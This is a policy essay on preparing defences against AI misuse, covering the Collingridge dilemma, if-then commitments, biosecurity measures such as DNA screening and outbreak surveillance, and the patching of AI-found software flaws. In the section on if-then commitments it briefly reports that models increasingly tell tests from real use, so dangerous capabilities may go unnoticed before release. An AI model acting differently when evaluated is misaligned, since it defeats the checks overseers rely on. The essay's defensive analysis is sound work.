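In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem. People can control a technology in its early stages, but they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Open-weight models are an example. A government could easily have set conditions on their release before any capable ones existed, but it would have had to guess which abilities to worry about. Once people have downloaded a dangerous model, the government knows what to worry about but can't get the copies back.

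*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports that scholars have observed generative AI spreading faster than policy, with many of its risks becoming clear only after wide use. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that in a complex system, where one failure can set off others, an intervention delayed until full information is available may no longer work.

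*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. Genus and Stirling list several of his remedies: keeping more than one technical option open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and preferring decisions that can be corrected later. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests that governments keep regulation flexible enough to change as they learn, or that researchers explore early what futures a technology might lead to.

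People can understand a danger before they understand the technology behind it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that a factory process may be new while its pollutants are familiar: "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Most of the major successes in controlling environmental and safety risks over the past 40 years involved familiar hazards like these. The article finds risk harder to manage when a technology's capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined, which is a fair description of AI.

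Preparation against the harms of AI misuse can start much earlier than preparation against a particular kind of model, because the harms are easier to predict. Nobody in 2016 could have described the model that a terrorist might use in 2026. But a virus made with its help would still infect people in the same ways as other viruses, and hospitals would still need beds and protective equipment.

The UCLA article also gives a reason not to rely on catching up later. Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road and made them cleaner afterward, which worked because the environment mostly recovered. Society can likewise learn from losses to AI-assisted fraud as they occur, but it can't do this with a pandemic.

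Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest case of his dilemma, yet civilian reactors have caused far fewer deaths than people feared. The UCLA article attributes this to several layers of protection and to the small number of plants, run by competent organisations. The few companies that build frontier models could adopt similar protections, but it is much less likely that everyone who runs an open-weight model at home would do so.

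### Five tests for groundwork

These arguments suggest five questions to ask before starting on a defence early:

- **Does it take a long time?** If a defence takes only a month, people can usually wait until they know what they need.
- **Would it help in many scenarios?** Ord's nearsightedness does less damage to general skills and institutions than to a plan for one kind of AI.
- **Would it be worth having even if attackers never used AI?** If so, mistaken forecasts about AI waste less of the money.
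- **Can people reverse it cheaply?** Collingridge's advice was to expect mistakes and make them correctable.
- **Is it unlikely to backfire?** A published list of a country's weak points could help attackers more than defenders.

A proposal doesn't have to pass all five, but a long lead time isn't enough by itself. Suppose a danger will arrive in three years and last for ten, and a defence takes three years to build. A defence designed today has a 40% chance of suiting the danger. Waiting two years to learn more would raise the chance to 80%, but the defence would be two years late.

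| | Start today | Start in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Specific defence | 40% × 10 = 4 years of protection | 80% × 8 = 6.4 years |
| General defence, with an 80% chance of being suitable either way | 80% × 10 = 8 years | 80% × 8 = 6.4 years |

Work on the general defence should start immediately, but waiting is better for the specific one, even though it means two years without protection. This could change if the worst attacks were likely to come in those two years. Defenders may also be able to start now on the parts that every version needs and leave the rest until they know more.

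### The fear of provoking bad regulation

Karnofsky was more worried that misuse work would backfire than that technical research would. He feared that people paid to think and talk about misuse would try to attract as much attention as possible, and that governments would respond by regulating AI too early. In 2016 he thought regulation would probably do more harm than good, by slowing down useful systems that posed little risk or driving research underground or abroad. He also worried that alarming talk would make AI researchers who opposed regulation hostile to the whole subject.

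He was nevertheless interested in supporting institutions that could give the public a credible analysis of whether and when governments should step in, even if those institutions advised against it for the foreseeable future. His reason was that people were already paying enough attention to AI's risks, some of it exaggerated, that he considered premature regulation a real risk whatever Open Philanthropy did.

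Ten years later, heavy early regulation has not arrived. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal requirements. Karnofsky's fear looks overstated on this evidence, although careful funders may have helped keep it from coming true.

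His concern about exaggeration looks better founded, since popular fears about AI and biological weapons went beyond the evidence. But experts have underestimated AI's progress as well as overestimated how much it helps beginners. People exaggerating to get attention would not have underestimated AI's progress, so the difficulty of forecasting AI probably explains both errors better.

The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 was abrupt and legally uncertain, and it resembles what Karnofsky feared. But a suspected jailbreak prompted it, not a campaign by people paid to study misuse. Officials without a plan have to improvise when such news arrives, so too little preparation can also lead to bad regulation.

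Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Deciding now and acting later

If-then commitments, in which people decide now what they will do if a particular capability appears later, can ease that dilemma. For example, a developer might promise that if a model helps novices plan a biological attack in a controlled trial, it will withhold the model until outside experts have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. The promise restricts nothing until the trial produces that result. Someone who thinks AI will never be that dangerous can agree to it and expect to lose little, so the two sides don't have to settle their argument about the future first.

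Companies already work partly this way. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 of them published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they would manage risks as their models improved. Several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. Anthropic, for example, applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

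The test that triggers such a commitment may be its weakest part. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. A company that judges its own tests may also be tempted to interpret a borderline result in its own favour, and it can rewrite a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

The response also has to be quick enough. A law that takes two years to pass and enforce will come too late if the legislature waits for the capability to appear in a frontier model. The legislature would have to act on an earlier warning sign, or draft most of the law in advance and leave only the final vote.

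### Where a defence can interrupt an attack

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a method for finding defences that society could prepare. It follows a capability through five steps: someone develops it, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Society can intervene before each step.

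In one example of misuse, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing emails, which are phishing messages tailored to their recipients. The target is an arms manufacturer.

| Step | What happens | What could prevent it or limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can write convincing emails | Train the model to refuse suspicious requests |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Keep the model on the company's servers and close abusive accounts |
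| Use | The criminal sends emails to the manufacturer's staff | Make staff contact details harder to find and punishment more likely |
| Initial harm | An employee falls for one, and the criminal reaches secret files | Train staff, flag suspicious emails, and require a colleague's approval to open the files |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies the weapon | Mix false documents with the real ones, and discourage engineers from working for that state |

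Measures at the first two steps change what AI can do or who can use it. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the other three steps adaptation, because they reduce the harm without changing the AI. Adaptation tends to do well on the tests for groundwork because staff training and approval rules, for example, work whether or not a criminal uses AI.

Defenders can still limit the harm after the theft in the last row has succeeded, though this is easy to overlook. Documents alone are often not enough to build a weapon, so the foreign state may also need engineers who know what the documents leave out. The stolen files are much less useful if the state can't hire those engineers or can't tell which documents are false.

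A hypothetical example illustrates the advantage of intervening at several steps. Suppose there are five steps, and a measure at each stops half of the attempts that reach it. Of 1,000 attempts, about 31 would get through. If criminals switched to an open-weight model that made the first two measures useless, 125 would get through. If defenders had relied on those two measures alone, all 1,000 would get through. Real defences would probably do worse, because a criminal skilled enough to get past one measure is more likely to get past the next.

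Bernardi and colleagues want societies to repeatedly identify and forecast risks, find possible responses, and carry them out while measuring whether they work. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this, which emphasises learning more than withstanding a single attack. Knowledge doesn't guarantee action, though, and they note that societies took decades to adopt measures against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

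### How the proposals of 2016 have aged

Karnofsky's least specific proposals have held up best. He wanted more institutions with strong policy expertise, and programmes to train people who understood both AI research and its risks. Ord thought this kind of work should come early. Institutions and experts take years to develop, and they can turn to whatever danger emerges. Much of what people now know about uplift comes from specialised organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute, which did not exist in 2016. But governments might have created such organisations anyway once chatbots became popular, so their usefulness doesn't prove that early philanthropy was needed. These organisations also have a reason to keep their subject in the news, which was Karnofsky's original fear.

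His proposal to look for warning signs was sound, but nobody could have chosen the right signs at the time. A test of virology troubleshooting would have been useless for assessing a program that played Atari games. Even once researchers had such a test, experts misjudged when a model would do well on it, and it was unclear what a high score meant for beginners.

Each warning sign also needs a planned response. OpenAI's staff got an alert before the Hugging Face break-in but let the test continue, and a company could ignore signs of a malicious customer in the same way. Karnofsky's proposal would have been stronger with an if-then commitment for each sign.

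Scenario analysis has a more mixed record. Detailed stories about future AI go out of date quickly, so they are a poor basis for building anything expensive. But they are easy to discard, and they let people rehearse decisions. Such a rehearsal could have helped the American government decide how to respond to the suspected jailbreak in June 2026, but if anyone ran one, it had little visible effect on the order.

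Drones and surveillance were reasonable starting points because people could already study them in 2016, but they were a poor guide to where the misuse of general-purpose AI would appear. Bengio and colleagues divide malicious use into AI-generated content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Neither drones nor surveillance has its own heading, although this is partly because their report concentrates on general-purpose systems.

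Lessons about drones also transfer badly to language models, because police can seize a drone but not every copy of a model. Surveillance has remained more relevant, because the checks on government abuse that someone could have studied in 2016 still matter when the same government has better AI.

### Measuring how ready a society is

Much of the preparation that passes the tests still has little evidence to support it. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". Some measures, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature, while others, such as tools for detecting AI-generated content, are at an early stage. For most measures, they found little concrete evidence of effectiveness against harms involving AI, and many of their examples come from emergencies that did not involve AI.

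Those emergencies still offer lessons, including how one weak point can undermine preparation elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because road and rail problems kept airline employees from getting to work. A hospital that has restored its computers after a cyberattack could have similar trouble if its suppliers' computers are still down.

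Funding has increased since early 2025, but the totals are hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute awarded grants worth up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million resilience fund. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes the pledge covers. Anthropic's $10 million, which Bengio and colleagues also count, is for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects, so it does little to address misuse. For comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024.

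Bengio and colleagues think underinvestment in resilience is likely because its benefits are spread across society, while AI developers bear only part of the losses when things go wrong. A company that pays for a better emergency service, for example, protects its competitors' customers as well as its own.

Governments could direct money better if they knew where they were weakest. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring three things for each kind of risk. Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as poor public health or heavy dependence on digital services. Coping capacity is what a country can use immediately after an attack, including emergency crews and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists and screening purchases of dangerous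 materials.

A test of the method on Australia, using public data on cyber, chemical and biological risks, found several possible improvements, including larger health stockpiles, better screening of chemical and biological purchases, and more skilled cybersecurity staff. But it could not establish whether Australia was prepared enough, because there was no standard for adequate resilience and there were no comparable scores for other countries. Much of the information was out of date, and the test found no cybersecurity index that published its component scores in a useful form.

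A harder problem than incomplete data is that many of the proposed indicators are indirect, such as counting a country's users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to estimate how many cybersecurity professionals it has. Others record whether a plan exists, so a country could score well for an emergency plan that its hospitals have never practised. Governments would therefore need to run drills and check whether places with higher scores respond better.

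## Preparation against biological attack

Britain recently ran Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic drill in its history. Ministers, first responders and local officials had three days to deal with a new enterovirus from a fictional island. The designers kept the details of the disease secret so that participants would react much as they would in a real crisis. The findings will appear in winter 2026, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a report on the year to July 2026. Most of what the participants practised would be equally useful in a natural outbreak of animal origin, a laboratory accident or an attack by a terrorist using a chatbot.

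Many defences against biological attack work without any control over AI, because an attacker needs much more than a model. Steph Guerra leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research institute. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path to making and releasing a weapon. A supplier can refuse to sell the materials, and a health service can contain an outbreak even if everyone missed the earlier signs.

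A 2025 RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues concluded that biology currently favours the attacker, according to a summary in the online essay *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. The essay compares this with computer security, where defenders have to fix every flaw because an attacker needs to find only one.

### Two strategies from August 2026

RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* focuses on pandemics at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. In a RAND (2026) podcast, Guerra pointed out that one has already occurred naturally. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people, while COVID-19 has about 7 million confirmed deaths.

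RAND (2026) groups the strategy's nine measures by what they do. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, for example by reserving sensitive systems for vetted users. One expands the screening of biological materials and the people who buy them. Two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments. The other three are meant to deter attacks through early warning, attribution and a rapid response to outbreaks. Screening and the three deterrent measures would also help against an attacker who did not use AI.

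RAND expects limits on materials and information to work best against people with little money or training, while deterrent measures matter more against states and well-funded groups.

Sharing warning signs helps because each company sees only part of what a customer is doing. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a reprint of RAND's summary, says that signs that are ambiguous separately can form a recognisable pattern together. Suppose three companies serve the same million honest customers, and each notices something odd about 1% of them. Each company would have 10,000 people to investigate, which is far too many. If the three oddities were unrelated, only about one honest customer would show all three. The real number would be higher, since a virologist developing a vaccine might look odd to every company for the same good reason.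 Someone would also have to run the shared system and protect customers' data, and RAND says no organisation can provide such a system alone.

Monitoring has already caught some suspicious users. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel finds Anthropic's September 2026 report encouraging because the company detected and stopped every case of attempted misuse in it. But a company can describe only the cases it notices, so the report is poor evidence of how many Anthropic misses.

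*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, is mostly about what happens after prevention fails. One chapter covers prevention, and four cover detection, attribution, readiness and response, and resilience. Deterrence by resilience means discouraging an attack by making a country so good at containing and recovering from outbreaks that the attacker would gain little.

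Resilience might deter a government that weighs the gains from an attack against the risks. It would probably do less to deter someone who only wanted to cause panic, or who cared little whether the plan worked. But resilience saves lives even when it deters nobody, whereas a threat to retaliate is of little use once the attacker has ignored it.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can send a genetic sequence to a company as a computer file and receive the DNA in the post. Before shipping the DNA, a company that screens orders compares the sequence with a list of sequences of concern, such as parts of dangerous viruses, and confirms that the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. Manufacturers can build similar checks into machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

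Screening orders is probably the cheapest of the main defences, since the seller already has the order and the customer's details. It requires software, an up-to-date list and staff to examine possible matches, and it delays some honest customers' orders. In an open letter quoted by Hindustan Times, AI companies and scientists call screening one of the "best understood and least disruptive" biosecurity measures. In 2025, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected that a screening law combined with well-protected frontier models would cancel most of the risk that AI had added.

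Voluntary screening leaves a gap because customers can choose a supplier that doesn't screen, so even one such supplier in ten can undo much of the others' work. Firms that screen also pay for checks that their competitors can skip, which gives every firm a reason to do less. A law requiring all suppliers to screen their orders would solve both problems.

The United States has no such law, but its government issued a Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening in 2024. The Belfer Center finds that American frameworks have improved screening for federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier. It wants all suppliers to verify customers, keep their lists of dangerous sequences current and report suspicious orders.

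The open letter asks the American government to require universal screening and record-keeping. Its signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hindustan Times reported in autumn 2026 that legislative efforts were continuing but no law had passed. The letter is easy for the AI companies to sign because the requirement would fall mainly on another industry, but that doesn't weaken the case for the law.

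Britain's official guidance on screening is not legally binding. The UK government has surveyed how widely suppliers and users follow it, and plans to decide by about July 2027 whether to give it legal force. The government also intends to consider options for legislation on dangerous biological uses of AI "as soon as parliamentary time allows". British and European Union officials have held a technical exchange that covered how to align their approaches to screening, but these talks create no duties for suppliers.

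More than two years after the American framework, neither the United States nor Britain requires every supplier to screen. The earlier assumption that passing and enforcing a screening law would take 24 months now looks optimistic.

### Biological data and design tools

Some AI models produce sequences of DNA or protein instead of text. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two of these biological design tools to create 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. It adds that a fairly small model can do this work after training on detailed biological data. Controls on large computing clusters are therefore a poor way to oversee these tools, and governments have to consider the data and the tools themselves.

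The UK government has published guidance on safeguards for organisations that hold large collections of British genomic data, and will review whether to make the guidance law. This is a modest start, because the guidance covers only one kind of data and does not cover the tools trained on it.

A DNA supplier that receives an unfamiliar sequence can't easily tell whether its designer wanted a medicine or something harmful. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that design tools keep a record of each step. Each entry would include a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry would create a visible mismatch. Hardware in the designer's computer would sign the record, and a shared log would allow entries to be added but not deleted.

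All these techniques already work in other fields. Berke and colleagues think the harder problems are that nobody has the job of running the log, keeping records would burden some researchers much more than others, and few institutions have staff to read the records and act on them. They want policymakers to settle who would govern the system before spending more on the technology. Even a complete record of how someone designed a sequence might reveal little about what they intended to do with it.

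*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) also favours checking such logs before anyone makes the DNA, and filtering the inputs and outputs of design tools. Its list includes enforcing existing rules on materials and equipment, which requires no new technology. Google DeepMind has demonstrated an early version of another approach, a watermark that stays in a protein after a laboratory makes it. Overall, this is the least developed of the defences and the most likely to hinder useful research if regulators control the wrong data or tools.

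### Finding an outbreak early

Hospitals usually test patients for particular diseases, so an unfamiliar pathogen can produce a series of negative results. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so doctors don't have to know what they are looking for. In principle, it can find a pathogen that nobody has seen before, including an engineered one.

The UK government reports that 18 National Health Service sites are setting up this service for patients with severe respiratory illness. It had planned to expand from 10 hospital trusts to as many as 30, and now hopes to reach 30 sites within a year. The tests take seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard ones. Eight large hospital sites also send data to a national platform. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the platform received about 900 samples and found a microbe that could explain the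 illness in more than 90% of them.

That result shows the method works on sick patients, but a national warning system also has to test an infected patient early. If one infected person in 100 becomes severely ill, and the hospitals with the new test treat a tenth of the severe cases, the network can test about one in every 1,000 people infected. Doubling the number of hospitals would raise that to one in 500. If infections double every four days, the warning would come only four days earlier.

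Testing sewage can help detect outbreaks because people shed some viruses before they feel ill, or without ever going to hospital. Britain has tested sewage for polio since 2014 and also monitored it during the COVID-19 pandemic. A newer system collects samples at 31 sites and tests for 12 priority pathogens. Over the next year, the government plans to sample more sewage from towns, hospitals and transport, and to test the air in crowded places.

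Earlier detection is valuable because outbreaks grow quickly. At the same rate of growth, finding an outbreak two weeks sooner means about one-eleventh as many infections when the response begins. The benefit disappears if officials spend those two weeks arguing over who should act. Britain's Biothreats Radar combines government data with public sources, which should help 14 departments and agencies see the same information. Officials used it during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026.

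The Belfer Center considers outbreak detection too reactive for the risks from AI, since public health systems often notice a threat only after it has begun to spread. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American policymakers, calls for investment in disease surveillance and diagnostics that use AI. Better analysis can get more information from each sample, but somebody still has to collect the samples and pay for the tests every year, even when they find nothing alarming.

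### Tracing an attack to its source

An attacker who secretly uses a pathogen may hope that people mistake the outbreak for a natural one. Attribution makes that mistake less likely. Investigators sequence the organism, look for signs that someone grew it in a laboratory or altered its genes, and combine the results with police work and intelligence. They also have to document who handled each sample, or a court may reject the evidence.

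Britain is building this capability across a group of laboratories called the UK Microbial Forensics Consortium. The work is cheap by biosecurity standards, and one recent round of research received £1.5 million. In the past year the laboratories received their first shared analysis tool, and the consortium drafted common procedures and completed a computer exercise in detecting genetic engineering. The government expects to declare a basic capability in 2027.

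The Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory sees fresh interest at the Pentagon in deterring biological attacks. In a workshop summary, CGSR (2026) explains that timely detection and attribution are central to deterrence because biological weapons can be used in secret. It judges the necessary technologies "largely available" but says nobody has yet combined them into one system.

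Attributing an attack is useful, but it deters a state only if serious consequences follow. Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands analysed samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny and concluded that Russia had poisoned him with a toxin called epibatidine. They could then take the evidence to international bodies. But Britain had also blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, so on the British account, being caught once did not stop Russia from using such a weapon again.

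### Protective equipment, vaccines and treatments

Masks, gowns and clean air reduce the spread of many infections, and people can use them before anyone has identified the virus. An outbreak shrinks once each infected person passes the virus to fewer than one other on average. Suppose that without precautions each person infects three others. Protective equipment that halved transmission would lower this to 1.5, and isolating the sick would lower it to 1.8 if it prevented 40% of infections. The outbreak would keep growing under either measure alone, but both together would lower the number to 0.9, and the outbreak would slowly die out.

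Governments can buy equipment much faster than they can build a vaccine factory, but only if manufacturers have some to sell. In a pandemic every country wants it at once, so the useful preparations are stockpiles, supply contracts and distribution plans. The UK government intends to replenish its stockpiles and sign such contracts under a pandemic strategy worth around £1 billion, which also covers vaccines, treatments, surveillance and testing. A £2 million competition for new biosecurity technologies includes a category for protective systems that don't involve medicines.

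Vaccines and treatments take longer because scientists have to identify the pathogen, then design, test and mass-produce a product. The 100 Days Mission, an international effort that Britain supports, aims to have safe and effective ones within 100 days. Even that would be too slow on its own. Infections that doubled every four days could double 25 times in that period, and could spread through a whole population well before it ended. If equipment and isolation lengthened the doubling time to 25 days, infections would grow only sixteenfold over the same period. A country that invests in fast vaccines therefore also needs a way to slow the spread until they arrive.

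In September 2025, Moderna opened a centre in Oxfordshire that can develop and produce mRNA vaccines. Manufacturers can adapt these vaccines to a new virus by changing the genetic instructions in them. In April 2026, Moderna and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccines, began a trial of an H5N1 bird flu vaccine that will involve about 4,000 adults in Britain and the United States. Testing a vaccine before the virus spreads widely among people saves time that an emergency programme could not make up later, although a different virus might cause the next pandemic.

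Laboratories take years to build. The UK government has announced more than £1.83 billion for a network of national biosecurity centres, including £1 billion for Weybridge, which specialises in animal disease. In July 2026 Weybridge's main science building was still in the final stages of design, although construction of temporary laboratories had begun.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026, Britain announced its own institution for using AI in these defences. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit that will bring together AI researchers and biologists. Its first tasks are to detect emerging threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. It will also work with the medicines regulator to prepare for health emergencies and inform the regulation of AI-designed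 medicines.

The headline figure of up to £300 million includes up to £200 million in non-cash contributions from AI companies. The government will provide the other £100 million. OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant systems. Anthropic will contribute up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Credits can help scientists analyse sequences or design vaccine candidates, but they can't pay for nurses, sewage samplers or warehouses of masks. They may also cost the companies less than their stated value.

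Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that another £65 million will go to biological surveillance and countermeasures against priority pathogens. This brings public funding for the wider National AI Biosecurity Initiative to £165 million, much less than the government has promised for Weybridge alone.

The lab's first tasks meet the tests for early work, because faster detection and better vaccines would be valuable even if no terrorist ever used AI. Its dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic is a weakness, because they supply its tools and also sell models that can add to the danger. The government also hopes to attract philanthropic funding, which could reduce this dependence. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research too. It has its own programme with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, and The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an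 AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* says it has formed more than 15 partnerships to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.

The lab's first tasks do not include protective equipment. AI may be less useful there than in vaccine design, and an institution with a mission to use AI will naturally look for problems that AI can solve. Another organization therefore has to make sure that masks are available.

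### Where to start and what is missing

The five tests for groundwork favour some of these defences over others.

| Defence | Slow to build? | Useful without AI misuse? | Cheap to reverse? | Main way it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding DNA screening | Yes, because it needs a law | Yes | Yes | Delays to honest research |
| Oversight of data and design tools | Yes | Partly | Partly | Blocking useful science |
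| Outbreak detection | Yes | Yes | Partly | False alarms and loss of privacy |
| Attribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accusing the wrong country |
| Protective equipment | Less so | Yes | Yes, though unused stock expires | Little |
| Vaccine capacity | Yes | Yes | No | Accidents in research on dangerous viruses |

The remaining test is whether a defence helps in many scenarios. Outbreak detection, protective equipment and vaccine capacity do best, since they also work against natural pandemics and laboratory accidents. Screening covers fewer scenarios but is cheap, and a legislature can amend the rules as it learns. Oversight of design tools depends most on guesses about future technology, so it makes sense to follow Berke and colleagues in deciding who would run a system before building one.

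Many of these proposals have lacked a plan for who will do what. RAND and Helena, an American organisation that works on global problems, held two workshops in Washington to supply one. The first, in January 2026, produced a set of measures with preliminary roadmaps (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026, *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*). At the second, on 7 May, fifteen experts in security, health and AI policy met to turn those measures into detailed plans. According to RAND, they identified what resources each measure would need, who would have to be involved, what could delay it and how to tell whether it was working. These are the right questions, but a workshop can't assign a budget or give an agency new powers, so governments and companies still need to adopt the plans.

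RAND warns that several of its safeguards will lose their effect if the United States acts alone. This is especially true of DNA screening, because a national law leaves suppliers in other countries free to skip the checks. An international agreement could close that gap, but the United States and Britain have not imposed binding rules on their own suppliers, so they would find it hard to ask other governments to do so.

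## Preparation against cyberattack and at AI developers

A software repair, or patch, can reach people faster than a vaccine because it doesn't have to be manufactured or injected. Everyone who uses the software can download it within minutes of its release. Defenders can also use the same AI models as attackers. An AI that can exploit a flaw is just as useful for checking that a patch has fixed it, as Murray points out in *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks*.

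Organisations can be slow to install patches. A hospital may run equipment that stops working after an update, and a school or small water company may have no staff who can test one first. Publishing a patch also helps attackers find the flaw, since they can compare the old version of the program with the new one. Organisations that don't install the patch promptly are therefore in more danger than before it was published.

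Suppose a water company takes 60 days to install a patch. If attackers need 50 days to turn the published patch into a working attack, they have 10 days to use it. If AI lets them build the attack in one day, they have 59. Estonian officials, academics and industry specialists write in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) that the time between a flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it has already fallen from months to days, and sometimes to hours.

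### One flaw, from discovery to repair

PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70% of the world's websites. In 2024, its first outside security audit in several years found a weakness, but nobody knew how to use it to take over a server. The PHP Foundation's engineers feared that a fix would slow PHP down or break programs that depended on it, and work on the fix stalled and restarted for months, as Greig reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026).

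The weakness became urgent in August 2026, after researchers at the security firm Calif combined it with a second flaw to build a working attack. They used both frontier AI and their own expertise, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Richter (2026) identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*. A researcher at another firm, Wiz, told WIRED that the weakness had gone unrepaired because no attacker could have used it, "at least, not a human one".

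| Stage | When | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors have found the weakness, but nobody releases a fix | 2024 to 11 August 2026 | About two years |
| Developers prepare a fix in secret | 11 August to 21 October | 71 days |
| Amazon records the first known attempt to attack | 17 October | 4 days before the fix |
| Website owners install the fix | From 21 October | Hours for some, but about half of vulnerable systems may never get it |

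The longest delays came before anyone understood the danger and after the fix was available. AI helped end the first delay but did much less about the second, which depends on thousands of separate website owners installing the fix. Cisco Talos, a security research group, estimates that half of vulnerable systems may go without a patch. Another analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive fixes.

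The flaws did not stay secret for the full 71 days. Amazon recorded the attempt of 17 October on a decoy server that it runs to attract attackers, and could not say how the attacker had learned of the flaws. Calif then accidentally published a video of its own attack. The PHP Foundation also accused Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance, of releasing it early. Even without leaks, the flaws might not have stayed secret much longer. OpenAI, Wiz and the security firm Trail of Bits had found them in their own audits, so an attacker with a similar model could probably have found them too.

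After the fix came out, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, counted tens of thousands of attempted attacks in 45 minutes and millions by the evening. Few may have succeeded. The PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack by 24 October, although Amazon described the flaws as "broadly exploited in the wild". Cloudflare had started blocking such traffic hours before the announcement, even for customers on its free plan. Filtering of this kind is one of the best ways to help organisations that patch slowly, because one company can protect many websites without waiting for their owners to act.

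A flaw can disrupt public services even if nobody exploits it, because owners may take their systems offline to protect them. Britain took down 32 government services, mostly as a precaution, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis closed its public database of economic statistics.

Rushed repairs can also cause trouble. During a week of cancelled flights and banking problems in November, Senator Mark Warner blamed the strain of patching so many AI-discovered flaws at once. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) identifies only one recent outage that officials had publicly tied to AI, in an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA), where staff were installing patches. JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft gave other explanations for their failures, and the aviation regulator had not yet found an underlying cause. Warner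 may be right, but there is still little evidence for his explanation.

### Giving defenders the strongest models first

Two AI companies have given selected defenders early access to their best cyber models to help them get ahead of attackers. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with 12 technology companies and more than 40 other organisations. The participants used Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model, to search widely used software for flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update from 22 May, reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It said that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch the flaws AI had found.

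Maintainers had fixed few of the flaws by then. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, and only 97 (about 6%) had confirmed patches. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity findings (14%), according to an article reposted on longform.social. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, and they were also dealing with many poor AI-written bug reports.

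Glasswing was only weeks old, so these rates are less concerning than they would be for a mature programme. Even the flaws that PHP's developers treated as their top priority took ten weeks to fix. The Alliance also calculates that maintainers had patched less than 1% of everything found, but that figure is less useful because it leaves out any flaws that the partner companies fixed in their own products.

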